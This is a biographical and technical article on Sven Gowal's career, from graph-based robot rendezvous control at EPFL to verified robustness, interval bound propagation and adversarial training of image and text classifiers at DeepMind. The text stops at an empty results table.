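# Sven Gowal: from robotics research at EPFL to robustness and watermarking at Google DeepMind

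## Education, robotics research and the move to Google

Sven Gowal is a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory. He trained as a roboticist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) and then joined Google. Since 2018 most of his papers have dealt with neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most modern AI, which learn from examples. Much of that work studies whether somebody can make a network fail by changing its input very slightly. More recently he has worked on watermarking, hiding a signal in AI-generated content so that a detector can recognise it later. The CSAuthors bibliography *Sven Gowal* lists at least 58 papers between 2009 and 2025. Nearly all of them have several authors, and an outsider can seldom tell who did what.

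His student years are the best-documented part of his career. According to EPFL's old page about him, he received his master's degree in October 2007 and joined the Distributed Intelligent Systems and Algorithms Laboratory in May 2008. He began a doctorate there in October 2008 under Alcherio Martinoli, the laboratory's director. He had already worked as a teaching assistant on a swarm intelligence course in the winter of 2006–2007. Martinoli (2026), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates the end of the doctorate to July 2013 and the thesis to August. The thesis was nominated for the 2014 ABB Award, which went to Amanda Prorok. She had begun her doctorate under Martinoli in the same month as Gowal and had written a paper with Gowal. After the doctorate, Martinoli lists two undated jobs for Gowal, first as a Senior Software Engineer at Google in Zurich and then as a Staff Research Engineer at DeepMind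 in London.

### Robots that have to meet

In *A Framework for Graph-Based Distributed Rendezvous of Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems*, Gowal (2013) addressed the problem of getting several robots scattered across a floor to drive to one spot that nobody has chosen in advance. "Distributed" means that no central computer directs the robots. "Nonholonomic" here means that each robot, like a car, can drive forwards or backwards and turn but cannot move sideways. The graph is a diagram with a dot for each robot and a line between any two that can detect each other.

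The classical solution comes from what control theorists call the consensus problem, and it's simplest for robots that can move freely along a line. Write their positions as a list x. The rule is

velocity = −Lx

where L, the graph Laplacian, is a table of numbers that encodes the diagram. Each robot has a row. The row holds the robot's number of neighbours in the robot's own column, −1 in the column of each neighbour, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplied out, the rule comes to something very plain: each robot adds up the signed gaps between itself and its neighbours, and moves at that speed.

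Suppose three robots form a chain at positions 0, 3 and 9, where the middle robot senses both others and the outer two sense only the middle one. The rows of L are then (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The first robot has a neighbour 3 ahead, so its velocity is +3. The middle robot has one neighbour 3 behind and another 6 ahead, so its velocity is −3 + 6 = +3. The last robot has a neighbour 6 behind, so its velocity is −6. These velocities add up to zero because every gap enters the sum twice with opposite signs, so the average position stays at 4. The robots are at about 2.4, 3.95 and 5.7 after one unit of time, and at about 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 after three. They converge on 4 without any robot computing the average.

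The robots all meet only if the diagram is connected. If the link between the second and third robots failed at the start, the first two would meet at 1.5 and the third would stay at 9.

Real robots complicate this in two ways. The laboratory used the Khepera III, a two-wheeled robot 12 centimetres across, with an infrared module that measures the distance and direction to other robots. The Khepera III can't move sideways, and it has no map or shared compass to tell it where it is in the room. Falconi, Gowal and colleagues (2009) adapted the consensus rule to both limits in *Graph-Based Distributed Control for Non-holonomic Vehicles Engaged in a Reconfiguration Task*. Each robot combines the measured positions of its neighbours into a single target point, at distance e and angle α from its heading. It sets its forward speed in proportion to e·cos α and turns towards the target. The robot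 therefore drives straight towards a target directly ahead, and only turns when the target is directly to its left, where the cosine is zero.

To prove that this works, Falconi and colleagues used a Lyapunov function, a standard tool in control theory. Its value is positive whenever the system is away from its goal and can only fall as the system runs. In the chain above, the sum of the squared gaps would work as one. It starts at 3² + 6² = 45 and falls to about 5.5 after one unit of time. Falconi and colleagues acknowledged that the proof assumed perfect sensors, so they also ran tests in a simulator with 10% noise in the distances and 0.1 radians (about six degrees) in the angles. Over 1,000 runs, four simulated robots tried to form a square with a one-metre diagonal, sometimes among ten obstacles. They generally converged, and did so faster when robots passed on the positions of others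 hidden by an obstacle. Some teams settled into the wrong shape and stayed there, which Falconi and colleagues fixed by letting each robot change which corner of the square it was aiming for.

Earlier work had proved a theorem about ideal robots and simulated imperfect ones. In *Real-time Optimization of Trajectories that Guarantee the Rendezvous of Mobile Robots*, Gowal and Martinoli (2012) included noise in the theorem itself and then tested the method on hardware. They also wanted to let a user choose what the robots should minimise, such as energy use or sharp turns, without risking the rendezvous.

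Their method is receding horizon control. A robot predicts where its neighbours will be over the next three seconds, plans the optimal path for that period, follows the first part of it, and then plans again with fresh measurements. Robots that plan this way might never meet, so Gowal and Martinoli added a constraint. If all of a robot's neighbours are ahead of it, it must drive forwards, and if all of them are behind, it must reverse. If it has neighbours on both sides, it can move in either direction. The constraint stands in for a mathematical condition under which the expected value of the Lyapunov function (here a weighted sum of squared distances between neighbours) keeps falling. From that condition, they proved that the robots meet "almost surely", meaning with probability one.

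The guarantee requires that sensing be mutual and link the whole group, that the predictions have no systematic bias, and that the robots turn at some point. Gowal and Martinoli noted that the ahead-or-behind rule is not strictly equivalent to the condition in the proof, so their robots ran a practical approximation of what they had proved.

For the experiment they put Khepera III robots in an arena three metres square and compared the planner with an older reactive controller, one that responds to the latest measurement without planning ahead. There were four scenarios:

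- four robots start at random positions and meet;
- two robots, two metres apart and face to face, swap places;
- four robots cross the arena to reach each other's side;
- two robots meet while two others drive through the arena and get in the way.

Each controller ran ten times in each scenario, for 80 runs in total, while a camera-based tracking program recorded the robots' actual positions. No robots collided, and every rendezvous succeeded. The robots generally turned less with the planner than with the reactive controller, and the amount of turning varied less.

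The result is good but narrow. The runs show that a small robot with noisy sensors can plan quickly enough to drive more smoothly and still arrive. They don't show which controller is more reliable, because both succeeded every time. Gowal and Martinoli compared the two on turning, which their cost function for the planner penalised, while the reactive controller had no such penalty. Computing speed was a concern because a robot keeps moving while it calculates. In a companion paper, *Real-time Optimized Rendezvous on Nonholonomic Resource-Constrained Robots*, they tested how well two optimisation methods coped with delays on four real robots.

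Gowal worked on cars in these years too. With Riccardo Falconi and Martinoli he wrote *Local Graph-based Distributed Control for Safe Highway Platooning* (2010), about vehicles that travel in a close convoy. *A new collision warning system for lead vehicles in rear-end collisions* (2012), written with A. Cabrera and Martinoli, concerned the car that is hit from behind. He was also first author of a 2010 paper on a simulator for designing and evaluating intelligent vehicles.

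### Google, then DeepMind

After the thesis, the CSAuthors bibliography lists no paper by Gowal between 2013 and 2018. ML Anthology's *Gowal, Sven*, which covers only machine-learning venues, also begins in 2018. Gowal may still have been doing research during the gap, since many engineers at large companies publish nothing for years. The Zurich job presumably accounts for some or all of that time, but Martinoli gives no start or end date for it, and Google Research's *Sven Gowal* page lists publications but no employment history.

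The earliest firm date for Gowal at DeepMind is 28 March 2019, when the laboratory posted *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) on its website, with Gowal as one of the four authors. He had already written with Pushmeet Kohli and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham in 2018, so he may well have joined by then, though co-authorship doesn't prove it. He left EPFL in 2013 and worked for Google in Zurich at some point after that, but the year he moved to DeepMind is unknown.

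His exact current title is also uncertain. Martinoli's CV, dated 16 April 2026, lists Gowal's "current employment" as Staff Research Engineer, but a former supervisor's list of dozens of past students can easily be out of date. The entry still names the employer as "Deep Mind Inc.", although the laboratory has been called Google DeepMind since 2023.

The undated announcement of Gowal's seminar *A Perspective on Adversarial Robustness* could also mislead readers. It introduces him as a DeepMind speaker but then says that he "is studying graph-theoretic methods to control large groups of robots". Whoever wrote it copied his old EPFL biography, which describes only his time as a student. Gowal (2021) gave an invited talk with the same title at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, which suggests that the seminar took place around then, about eight years after he finished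 his robotics research.

Gowal's name reappeared on papers in 2018, in both neural network verification and recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, products or articles to show somebody. *Beyond Greedy Ranking: Slate Optimization via List-CVAE* (2019), by Ray Jiang, Gowal and colleagues, deals with "slates", the sets of items that a user sees together. A greedy system scores every item separately and shows the top few, which can produce a page of near-duplicates. The alternative is to compose the whole slate at once with a generative model, a network that learns to produce new examples of something.

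*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2019), with Timothy Mann as first author, addresses a different problem. The result a company cares about may take weeks to arrive, so the system has to learn from earlier signals. Mann also co-authored the slate paper and a 2018 verification paper with Gowal, who worked on recommender systems and verification in the same year.

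A smaller part of Gowal's work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He was sixth of seven authors on *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2021), led by Gabriel Dulac-Arnold. The team argued that methods that do well in artificial settings rest on assumptions that real systems rarely satisfy. They identified nine challenges, defined each one mathematically, measured its effect on leading algorithms, and released a set of simulated control tasks so that others could do the same. With Tsui-Wei Weng and others, Gowal also published a 2020 paper on how to evaluate the robustness of such systems in continuous control, in which a machine sets speeds or forces instead of choosing from a fixed set of actions.

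### Surviving an attack and being proved safe

Most of Gowal's work after 2018 depends on a distinction between testing and proof. DeepMind defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning what the system is meant to do. Programmers have long had ways to look for bugs, from small automatic tests to formal proofs of correctness. These methods are hard to apply to a neural network, which may contain hundreds of millions of learned numbers and has little structure that a programmer would recognise. Kohli and colleagues wrote that the prevailing practice is to train a system on one set of data and test it on another. This gives a fair idea of how often the system errs on ordinary inputs, but much less idea of what happens when somebody chooses an input to make it fail.

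An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a network classify a photo of a cat as a truck. To study these perturbations, researchers have to limit their size. The usual measure is the perturbation radius, written ε, which is the most that any single input value may change. In a digital image, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each value independently by up to eight steps.

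CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny images, uses pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. At a radius of 8/255, each number can take up to 17 values, so the number of permitted variants of a single image can run to 3,780 digits, which is far too many to test one by one.

Researchers can attack a model by searching for a variant of an image that fools it, then report how often the search fails. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. In the seminar abstract, Gowal said that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, had risen from 44% to 66% since work by Madry and colleagues in 2017. These figures are upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them.

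A model can survive some attacks and still be unsafe. Suppose a classifier takes two pixel values, a and b, between 0 and 1, and answers "cat" if 2a − b is above zero. For an image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the result is 0.2, so the answer is "cat". Now suppose each pixel can change by up to 0.1. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, and darkening both gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the answer is still "cat". A tester who tried only these changes might call the model robust. But darkening the first pixel and brightening the second gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

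With a formula this simple, the worst case can be calculated without guessing at attacks. An attacker can lower the result by at most 2ε through the first pixel and ε through the second, or 3ε in total. The answer is therefore safe against every perturbation as long as 3ε is less than 0.2, which means ε must be below about 0.067. This is a proof, so no later attack within that radius can change the answer. A crude proof method may fail to certify an image that is in fact safe, so the share of images it certifies is a lower bound on the share that are safe.

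In a real network, each layer's output feeds the next, so the worst case can no longer be read directly from the weights. Finding it exactly can take far too long. Gowal and his colleagues instead looked for bounds on it in the verification papers they began to publish in 2018.

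## Proving that small input changes cannot alter a network's answer

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham led the earliest of these papers, *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (March 2018), with Robert Stanforth, Gowal, Timothy Mann and Pushmeet Kohli as co-authors. The paper treats verification as a search for the worst permitted input. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest score, so an attack succeeds when the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class is above zero. If the largest value this difference can reach is below zero, no attack can work.

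Finding that maximum exactly is NP-hard, and exact solvers can take exponentially longer as a network grows. But any upper bound on the maximum that is below zero is enough for the proof.

A network is a chain of equations, each of which computes one layer's values from the layer before. Dvijotham and colleagues stopped requiring the values to satisfy these equations. Instead, for each unit, they multiplied the mismatch (the unit's value minus what its formula gives) by some number and added the result to the difference they wanted to maximise. The search then covers many combinations of values that the network could never produce, but it still covers every combination that the network can produce. For those, the mismatches are zero, so the added terms are zero too. The new maximum therefore can't be lower than the true one. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound for this reason, a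 result called weak duality.

Without the equations, the maximum splits into small problems that a computer can solve one unit at a time. The computer can then adjust the multipliers to lower the bound, which is valid whenever the user stops the process. If the bound never drops below zero, the method doesn't show whether the network's answer can change. Dvijotham and colleagues allowed five minutes for each pairing of an image with a wrong class. They got nearly exact bounds for small perturbations and the first useful bounds on CIFAR-10, though they admitted that the CIFAR-10 model was rather poor.

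Five minutes is far too long for training a network to be provably robust, because training would need a new bound for every image at every step. Two months later, in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to guess the multipliers. A bad guess makes the bound weaker, but the bound is still valid. The paper lists Dvijotham, Gowal and Stanforth as its primary contributors.

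### Interval bound propagation, step by step

By October 2018 the group had moved to a much cruder bound, interval bound propagation (IBP). Interval arithmetic goes back to the 1950s, and Matthew Mirman and colleagues had already trained networks with it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), this time with Gowal as first author, changed the loss, tightened the last step and worked out a training schedule. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* showed that, with these changes, IBP could beat more sophisticated bounds.

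IBP carries a lower and an upper bound for every unit through the network. A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units. The first unit computes x1 − x2 and the second computes x1 + x2 − 0.5. Each result passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting outputs are the scores of the true class and the wrong class, respectively. For the input (1, 0) the scores are 1 and 0.5, so the network answers correctly.

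Now let an attacker change each input by up to 0.1. IBP describes each range by its midpoint and its radius, which pass through a linear layer like this:

new midpoint = W × midpoint + b

new radius = |W| × radius

Here W is the layer's table of weights, b holds its constants, and |W| is W without its minus signs. The signs don't affect the radius because the attacker can push each input in whichever direction does more damage. Both units have a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the first lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7.

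A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so in the ReLU step IBP applies the function to both ends of the range. All the values here are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. A deeper network would repeat the two steps at every layer. After the last layer, IBP subtracts the lower bound on the true class's score from the upper bound on the wrong class's score, which gives 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. This is below zero, so no input change within this radius can alter the network's answer.

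At a radius of 0.15 the same sums give 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1, so the proof fails, but the network is still safe. The wrong score minus the true score is (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2), which simplifies to 2x2 − 0.5 because x1 cancels out. The exact maximum of this difference is −0.3 at a radius of 0.1 and −0.2 at 0.15. No attack can succeed below a radius of 0.25, but IBP stops proving anything at 0.125. IBP's bound is loose because it treats the two units as if they were unrelated. At a radius of 0.15, both units could reach their worst values at once only if x1 were 1.15 for one and 0.85 for the other.

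The dual approach can recover the lost proof. With both multipliers at zero, its bound at 0.15 is the same +0.1. With multipliers of 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, the bound is −0.2, which is exact. With multipliers of 0.5 and −0.5, the bound is −0.05, which isn't exact but is enough for a proof.

Gowal and colleagues used a remedy that takes less computation but works only at the end of the network, where most classifiers have a linear layer with no ReLU after it. They subtracted the true score from the wrong one before computing the bound, so that anything the two scores share could cancel. If the tiny network had no ReLUs, this would give 2x2 − 0.5 directly. The slack remains everywhere else in the network, but the whole calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

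### Why training tightens a loose bound

On an ordinary network, IBP's bounds can be too weak to prove much. Gowal and colleagues therefore made the bound part of the training. Their loss, the measure of error that training reduces, has two parts:

loss = κ × (error on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (error on the worst-case scores)

The worst-case scores are the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. The weight κ starts at 1 so that the network first learns the task, then falls, typically to one half. The radius ε starts at zero and rises slowly to its target. This gradual increase was essential. In tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, models trained at the full radius from the start reached at most 11.35% accuracy, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

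The worst-case part of the loss penalises slack in the bound as much as real weakness in the network, so training can reduce this part by finding weights that make the bound tight. If the two units in the tiny network were 1 − x2 and 0.5 + x2, the scores for (1, 0) would still be 1 and 0.5, and their difference would still be 2x2 − 0.5. But x1 would no longer appear in both units, so at a radius of 0.15 IBP would give 0.65 − 0.85 = −0.2, which is the exact worst case. This network makes the same decisions around this input as the old one, but IBP can prove that no change within that radius alters its answer.

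Something like this seems to happen in real networks. Gowal and colleagues checked their trained models with a much slower exact solver, switching to a fallback method if it didn't finish an image within ten minutes. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1), IBP alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, and the solver lowered it only to 8.05%.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Gowal co-authored, provides sharper evidence. Checking a small IBP-trained network with CROWN, whose bounds are normally much tighter, raised the verified error on MNIST at 0.3 from 10.68% to 65.26%, because training had fitted the network to IBP's particular method of proof.

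### The 2018 results and their price

Two of the results improved greatly on the published records that Gowal and colleagues chose for comparison. Verified error fell from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table of results also lists each network's ordinary error, the share of unaltered test images it gets wrong.

| Test images and radius | Ordinary error, standard training | Ordinary error, IBP | Verified error, IBP | Earlier verified error |
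|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.65% | 1.06% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66% | 29.84% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% | 67.96% | 78.22% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 48.84% | 84.04% | 93.87% | none |

IBP did worse on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 than the method of Eric Wong and colleagues, who had published a figure of 46.11%. When Gowal and colleagues trained their own models with Wong's method, they got 49.96%, practically the same as IBP, and an ordinary error of 36.01%, which was higher than IBP's. They concluded from experience that Wong's method does better when the radius is small.

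IBP's clearest advantage was its speed. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with Wong's method. This speed let Gowal and colleagues train larger networks than anyone had verified before, although the CIFAR-10 models still needed 3,200 passes on 32 of Google's specialised chips.

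The largest network was for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing, so the method could prove something at that scale. But the network isn't a usable classifier. It gets 84% of unaltered photographs wrong, and the proof covers only about 6%, against changes of a single brightness step per colour value. Gowal and colleagues wrote that the results pale beside the accuracy of larger non-robust models.

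The most serious objection to this approach is that it lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP tripled the ordinary error, and few people would accept a classifier that is wrong half the time in exchange for a guarantee on a third of its inputs. This may be partly because keeping the bounds tight limits how well the weights can fit the task. Gowal and colleagues found unusually sparse filters in the trained networks and inferred that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity.

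The guarantee is also narrow, covering only independent changes to pixel values within a radius of 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than that, so the proof does not cover shifts, rotations or new camera angles. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

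### CROWN-IBP and the missing term

Huan Zhang, who did part of the work as an intern at DeepMind, led the follow-up paper, with Gowal and Stanforth among the co-authors. Their method, CROWN-IBP, first runs IBP forwards to get a range for every unit. It then works backwards from the final scores, replacing each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. The network becomes a linear function of its input, so shared terms can cancel. A unit whose range is entirely positive needs no approximation, and the method would give the exact −0.2 for the tiny network above. CROWN-IBP works backwards only from the final scores because doing so from every unit in every layer, as CROWN does, is too slow for training large networks.

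Zhang and colleagues used the tighter bound early in training, when IBP is loosest, and moved gradually to pure IBP. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they kept the tighter bound throughout, and verified error fell to 46.03%, from 55.88% for IBP without the slow solver. This brought an IBP-based method level with Wong's. Verified error also fell from 8.21% to 7.02% on MNIST at 0.3, and reached 66.94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

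According to a footnote in the same paper, Gowal's team told Zhang and colleagues that the 2018 CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 needed an extra adversarial-training term, which is missing from the two-part loss in the 2018 paper. Without that term, the verified error was 72.91% with the slow solver and 73.52% with IBP alone. The earlier method with a second network had already reached 73.33%, at a slightly smaller radius. Zhang and colleagues' own IBP runs did somewhat better, at between 70.81% and 72.68%, but much of the 2018 gain at this radius seems to have come from the extra term.

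Zhang and colleagues also reported that training with pure IBP frequently diverged when they tried 35 network designs across MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the 2018 paper, Gowal and colleagues had called IBP stable after ten MNIST runs gave consistent results.

### From pixels to words

Po-Sen Huang led an extension to text, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), with Gowal, Stanforth, Dvijotham and Kohli among the co-authors. They asked whether a classifier would keep its answer after a few typos or synonym swaps. Text models turn each word or character into a list of numbers, and a box large enough to hold every permitted swap would also hold sentences in which every word had changed. So they used the sentences with exactly one swap as the corners of a smaller shape, and stretched it in proportion to the number of swaps allowed. Running each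 corner through the first layer gives that layer's bounds, and ordinary IBP computes the bounds for the remaining layers.

Text suits this kind of research because the variants are finite, and for short sentences a computer can try them all. A film-review sentence with up to three typos had at most about 1.4 million variants. An adversarially trained model scored 74.9% against the attack that Huang and colleagues used, but only 25.8% when they tried every variant. The IBP-trained model scored 73.1% on both tests, though its ordinary accuracy was lower (74.2% against 79.0%). In one case that the attack had missed, misspelling "seen" as "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed the verdict from negative to positive.

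This is the best evidence in the group's work that surviving an attack can be very different from being safe. But the gap depends on the number of variants. With synonyms, which offer fewer choices, exhaustive testing gave 76.5% for IBP and 74.6% for adversarial training.

Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added. Researchers have since tried IBP on models that read text one piece at a time and keep a running memory. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), plain IBP certified 46.0% and 51.0% in two training runs of one such model, Mamba. CROWN-IBP certified only 9.0% in each run, so although its bounds are tighter on image classifiers, they are evidently not tighter on every type of model.

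### Certified training in 2026

IBP is still part of the best methods for training provable networks, but researchers now usually combine it with adversarial training. Attacks underestimate the worst case and IBP overestimates it, so combining them gives a training signal between the two. A separate verifier then has to check the trained network to provide the proof, because the combined signal isn't a bound. The extra term in the 2018 CIFAR-10 model looks like an early version of this approach.

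Researchers still have only after-the-fact explanations for why a loose bound should train better than a tight one. Zhang and colleagues suspected that tighter methods force the weights to stay too small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites later work that attributes the difference to discontinuities, which make the tighter objective harder to optimise. The paper's own method trains a network to match the class probabilities of an adversarially trained "teacher" and uses IBP to keep the result provable. It reports the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks.

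Such records deserve some caution. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that earlier papers usually compared methods at one hand-picked balance between ordinary and certified accuracy. They instead searched automatically for each method's best settings across the whole range of balances. They found that many older methods had been poorly tuned and that recent progress looked smaller after proper tuning, especially at larger radii. No method was best in every comparison. Provably robust networks also still generally do far worse on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones.

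### Specification-driven machine learning

Gowal and colleagues ended the 2018 paper by calling it a step towards "specification-driven ML", which means training a system on required properties as well as examples, then proving that it has those properties. Resistance to pixel changes was meant to be one of many such properties. Kohli and colleagues also mentioned safety constraints and consistency with the laws of physics, and expected that stating such requirements could be much more efficient than relying on a network to learn them from data. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed Kohli, the reason for wanting proof is that a single mistake by a future autonomous system could have very large consequences, so even a small chance of failure may be unacceptable.

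Dvijotham and colleagues had already worked on some of these other properties in the dual paper. They trained a classifier to predict whether a project on the code-sharing site GitHub would pass 40 updates within 250 days, and bounded how often its prediction could flip if somebody altered the input features by up to 3%. In another test, they bounded how far an attacker could push the sum of two recognised digits from the true total. They also showed how to express a requirement that a network's output must never fall when an input rises. For example, one might want a price estimate never to fall as the floor area grows.

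Other researchers have since applied interval bounds to a network's weights instead of its input. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses them to guarantee a minimum level of performance for every version of the model within a given range of updates.

These proofs depend on someone writing the requirement as mathematics. That is easy for "no pixel changes by more than 8/255" and much harder for "recognise a pedestrian in any weather". In 2019, Kohli and colleagues acknowledged that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely, and that most work until then had dealt with small changes to images. They hoped future systems could start from partial specifications and learn the rest from human feedback.

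## Testing robustness under attack

The network that Gowal and his colleagues certified at 8/255 in 2018 misclassified half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. In later papers, he often accepted weaker evidence than proof in return for better classifiers. He and his colleagues used adversarial training, which gives no proof of robustness, and then attacked the trained networks as hard as they could to measure how many images were still classified correctly.

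Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017. It puts one search inside another:

find the weights that minimise the average, over all training images, of (the largest error that any permitted change can cause)

The inner search looks for the most damaging change to an image. The outer search then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. The two-pixel classifier from earlier, which answers "cat" if 2a − b is above zero, illustrates one round. With a radius of 0.1, the inner search moves the image from a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 to a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, which the classifier gets wrong. The outer update raises each weight in proportion to the pixel it multiplies, say by 0.08 and 0.18, so the rule becomes 2.08a − 0.82b. The changed image now gives 0.832 − 0.738 = 0.094, and the answer is "cat" again. The same change is also the worst case for the new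 rule, so no permitted change to this image can now produce a wrong answer.

With two pixels, the inner search is exact. An exact search would take far too long for a real network, so researchers train with a short one, usually of about ten steps, that may stop well short of the worst case. Tests use a much longer search, but it can still miss harmful changes, so a network's true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure.

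### Stronger tests

A weak attack overstates a network's robustness because it misses some harmful perturbations. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, showed that widely used tests had this problem. The usual search aims at whichever wrong class currently looks closest, which can lead it away from the only wrong class it could reach. Their method, MultiTargeted, targets each wrong class separately. In a toy problem with three classes, the usual search succeeded 75% of the time when given two tries, while MultiTargeted always succeeded. They proved that MultiTargeted always finds the worst case if the network is linear within the allowed perturbation radius, as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks very nearly are.

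The effect on published figures was modest. One well-known CIFAR-10 network had a listed accuracy of 56.53% under attack. A longer, better-tuned version of the usual search lowered this to 53.70%, and MultiTargeted lowered it only slightly further, to 53.07%. A comparison of two ImageNet networks changed more. One of them, which had extra layers meant to filter out adversarial noise, looked more robust under the usual search, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted. On an MNIST network, though, the usual search lowered accuracy slightly more than MultiTargeted did.

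### Three studies of adversarial training

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks to find out which factors affected robustness. Their baseline had 36 million weights and was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It classified 84.85% of test images correctly when they were unaltered and 50.80% under attack at 8/255.

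For the final tests they combined MultiTargeted with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. They needed both because a weaker attack can overstate a network's robustness. One of their networks scored 71.08% against a weaker attack and 60.63% against the combination. Attacks of this kind use the slope of the error to decide how to change each pixel. Some training methods make that slope misleading without removing the harmful perturbations, which is called gradient masking.

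The gain in the 2020 study came from several changes. TRADES, a loss that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, added 1.11 points to the baseline. Weight averaging, in which the network is tested with a running average of its weights instead of their final values, added 1.41, and replacing the ReLU with a smoother function added 0.8. Combining these changes in a network with 267 million weights gave a robust accuracy of 57.14%, up from the previous record of 53.74%.

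Extra data helped far more. Adding 500,000 photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection raised the baseline from 50.80% to 58.41%, and the large network reached 65.87%. About half of the improvement over the previous record with extra data, 59.53%, came from using a larger network. Doubling the extra photographs to a million lowered robust accuracy by 0.23 points. Gowal and colleagues took this as a sign that the added pictures were less relevant, although the drop is no bigger than the normal variation between their training runs. They attributed the overall result to small factors adding up and suspected that further progress might need fundamentally new techniques.

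The Tiny Images collection has since been withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures, which made it more useful to find a substitute for outside data. Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, Gowal, Dan Calian, Florian Stimberg, Olivia Wiles and Timothy Mann worked on this at DeepMind. Their 2021 paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, presented two ideas together and reached 64.20% without outside data. They then split the work into two papers with better results.

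One idea was to alter the existing images more heavily. Researchers routinely do this in ordinary training, but three earlier studies, including Gowal's own in 2020, had found that it didn't help adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues showed in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) that it does help when combined with weight averaging. The best method was CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another. CutMix and averaging raised the large network's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07% under the same combination of attacks, and its ordinary accuracy also rose.

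Their explanation starts from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images begins to fall partway through adversarial training while it keeps rising on the training images. An average over the later stages of training then includes networks that are getting worse. CutMix prevents the decline, so the average covers many networks that are about equally good but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one training run and found that each made about 888 errors, out of 10,000 test images, that neither of the others made. Averaging the snapshots' weights works roughly like combining their predictions. The team also tested combining predictions directly, and two separately trained CutMix networks together scored 3.82 points higher than one alone.

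The other idea was to make new images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. A non-robust classifier labelled its output, and the robust network trained on the real and generated images together. A million generated images raised the large network's robust accuracy to 63.58%. With 100 million generated images and longer training, it reached 66.10%, slightly more than the 2020 network achieved with half a million real photographs.

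Gowal and colleagues argued that a generator trained on only the same 50,000 images could still help, but that its images must be varied and fill gaps in the training set instead of repeating it. They checked this by finding each new image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other new images. When they made new images by blending pairs of training images, 90% of the results were closest to a training image. The diffusion model's images were as likely to be closest to a test image as to a training image (29% each). Variety mattered enough that even very blurry images, drawn from a simple statistical summary of each class, added 0.93 points. The benefit of generated images was much smaller on ImageNet, where they raised robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30% at a radius of 4/255.

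The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the network with 267 million weights, all at 8/255 and under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted.

| Training images and method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
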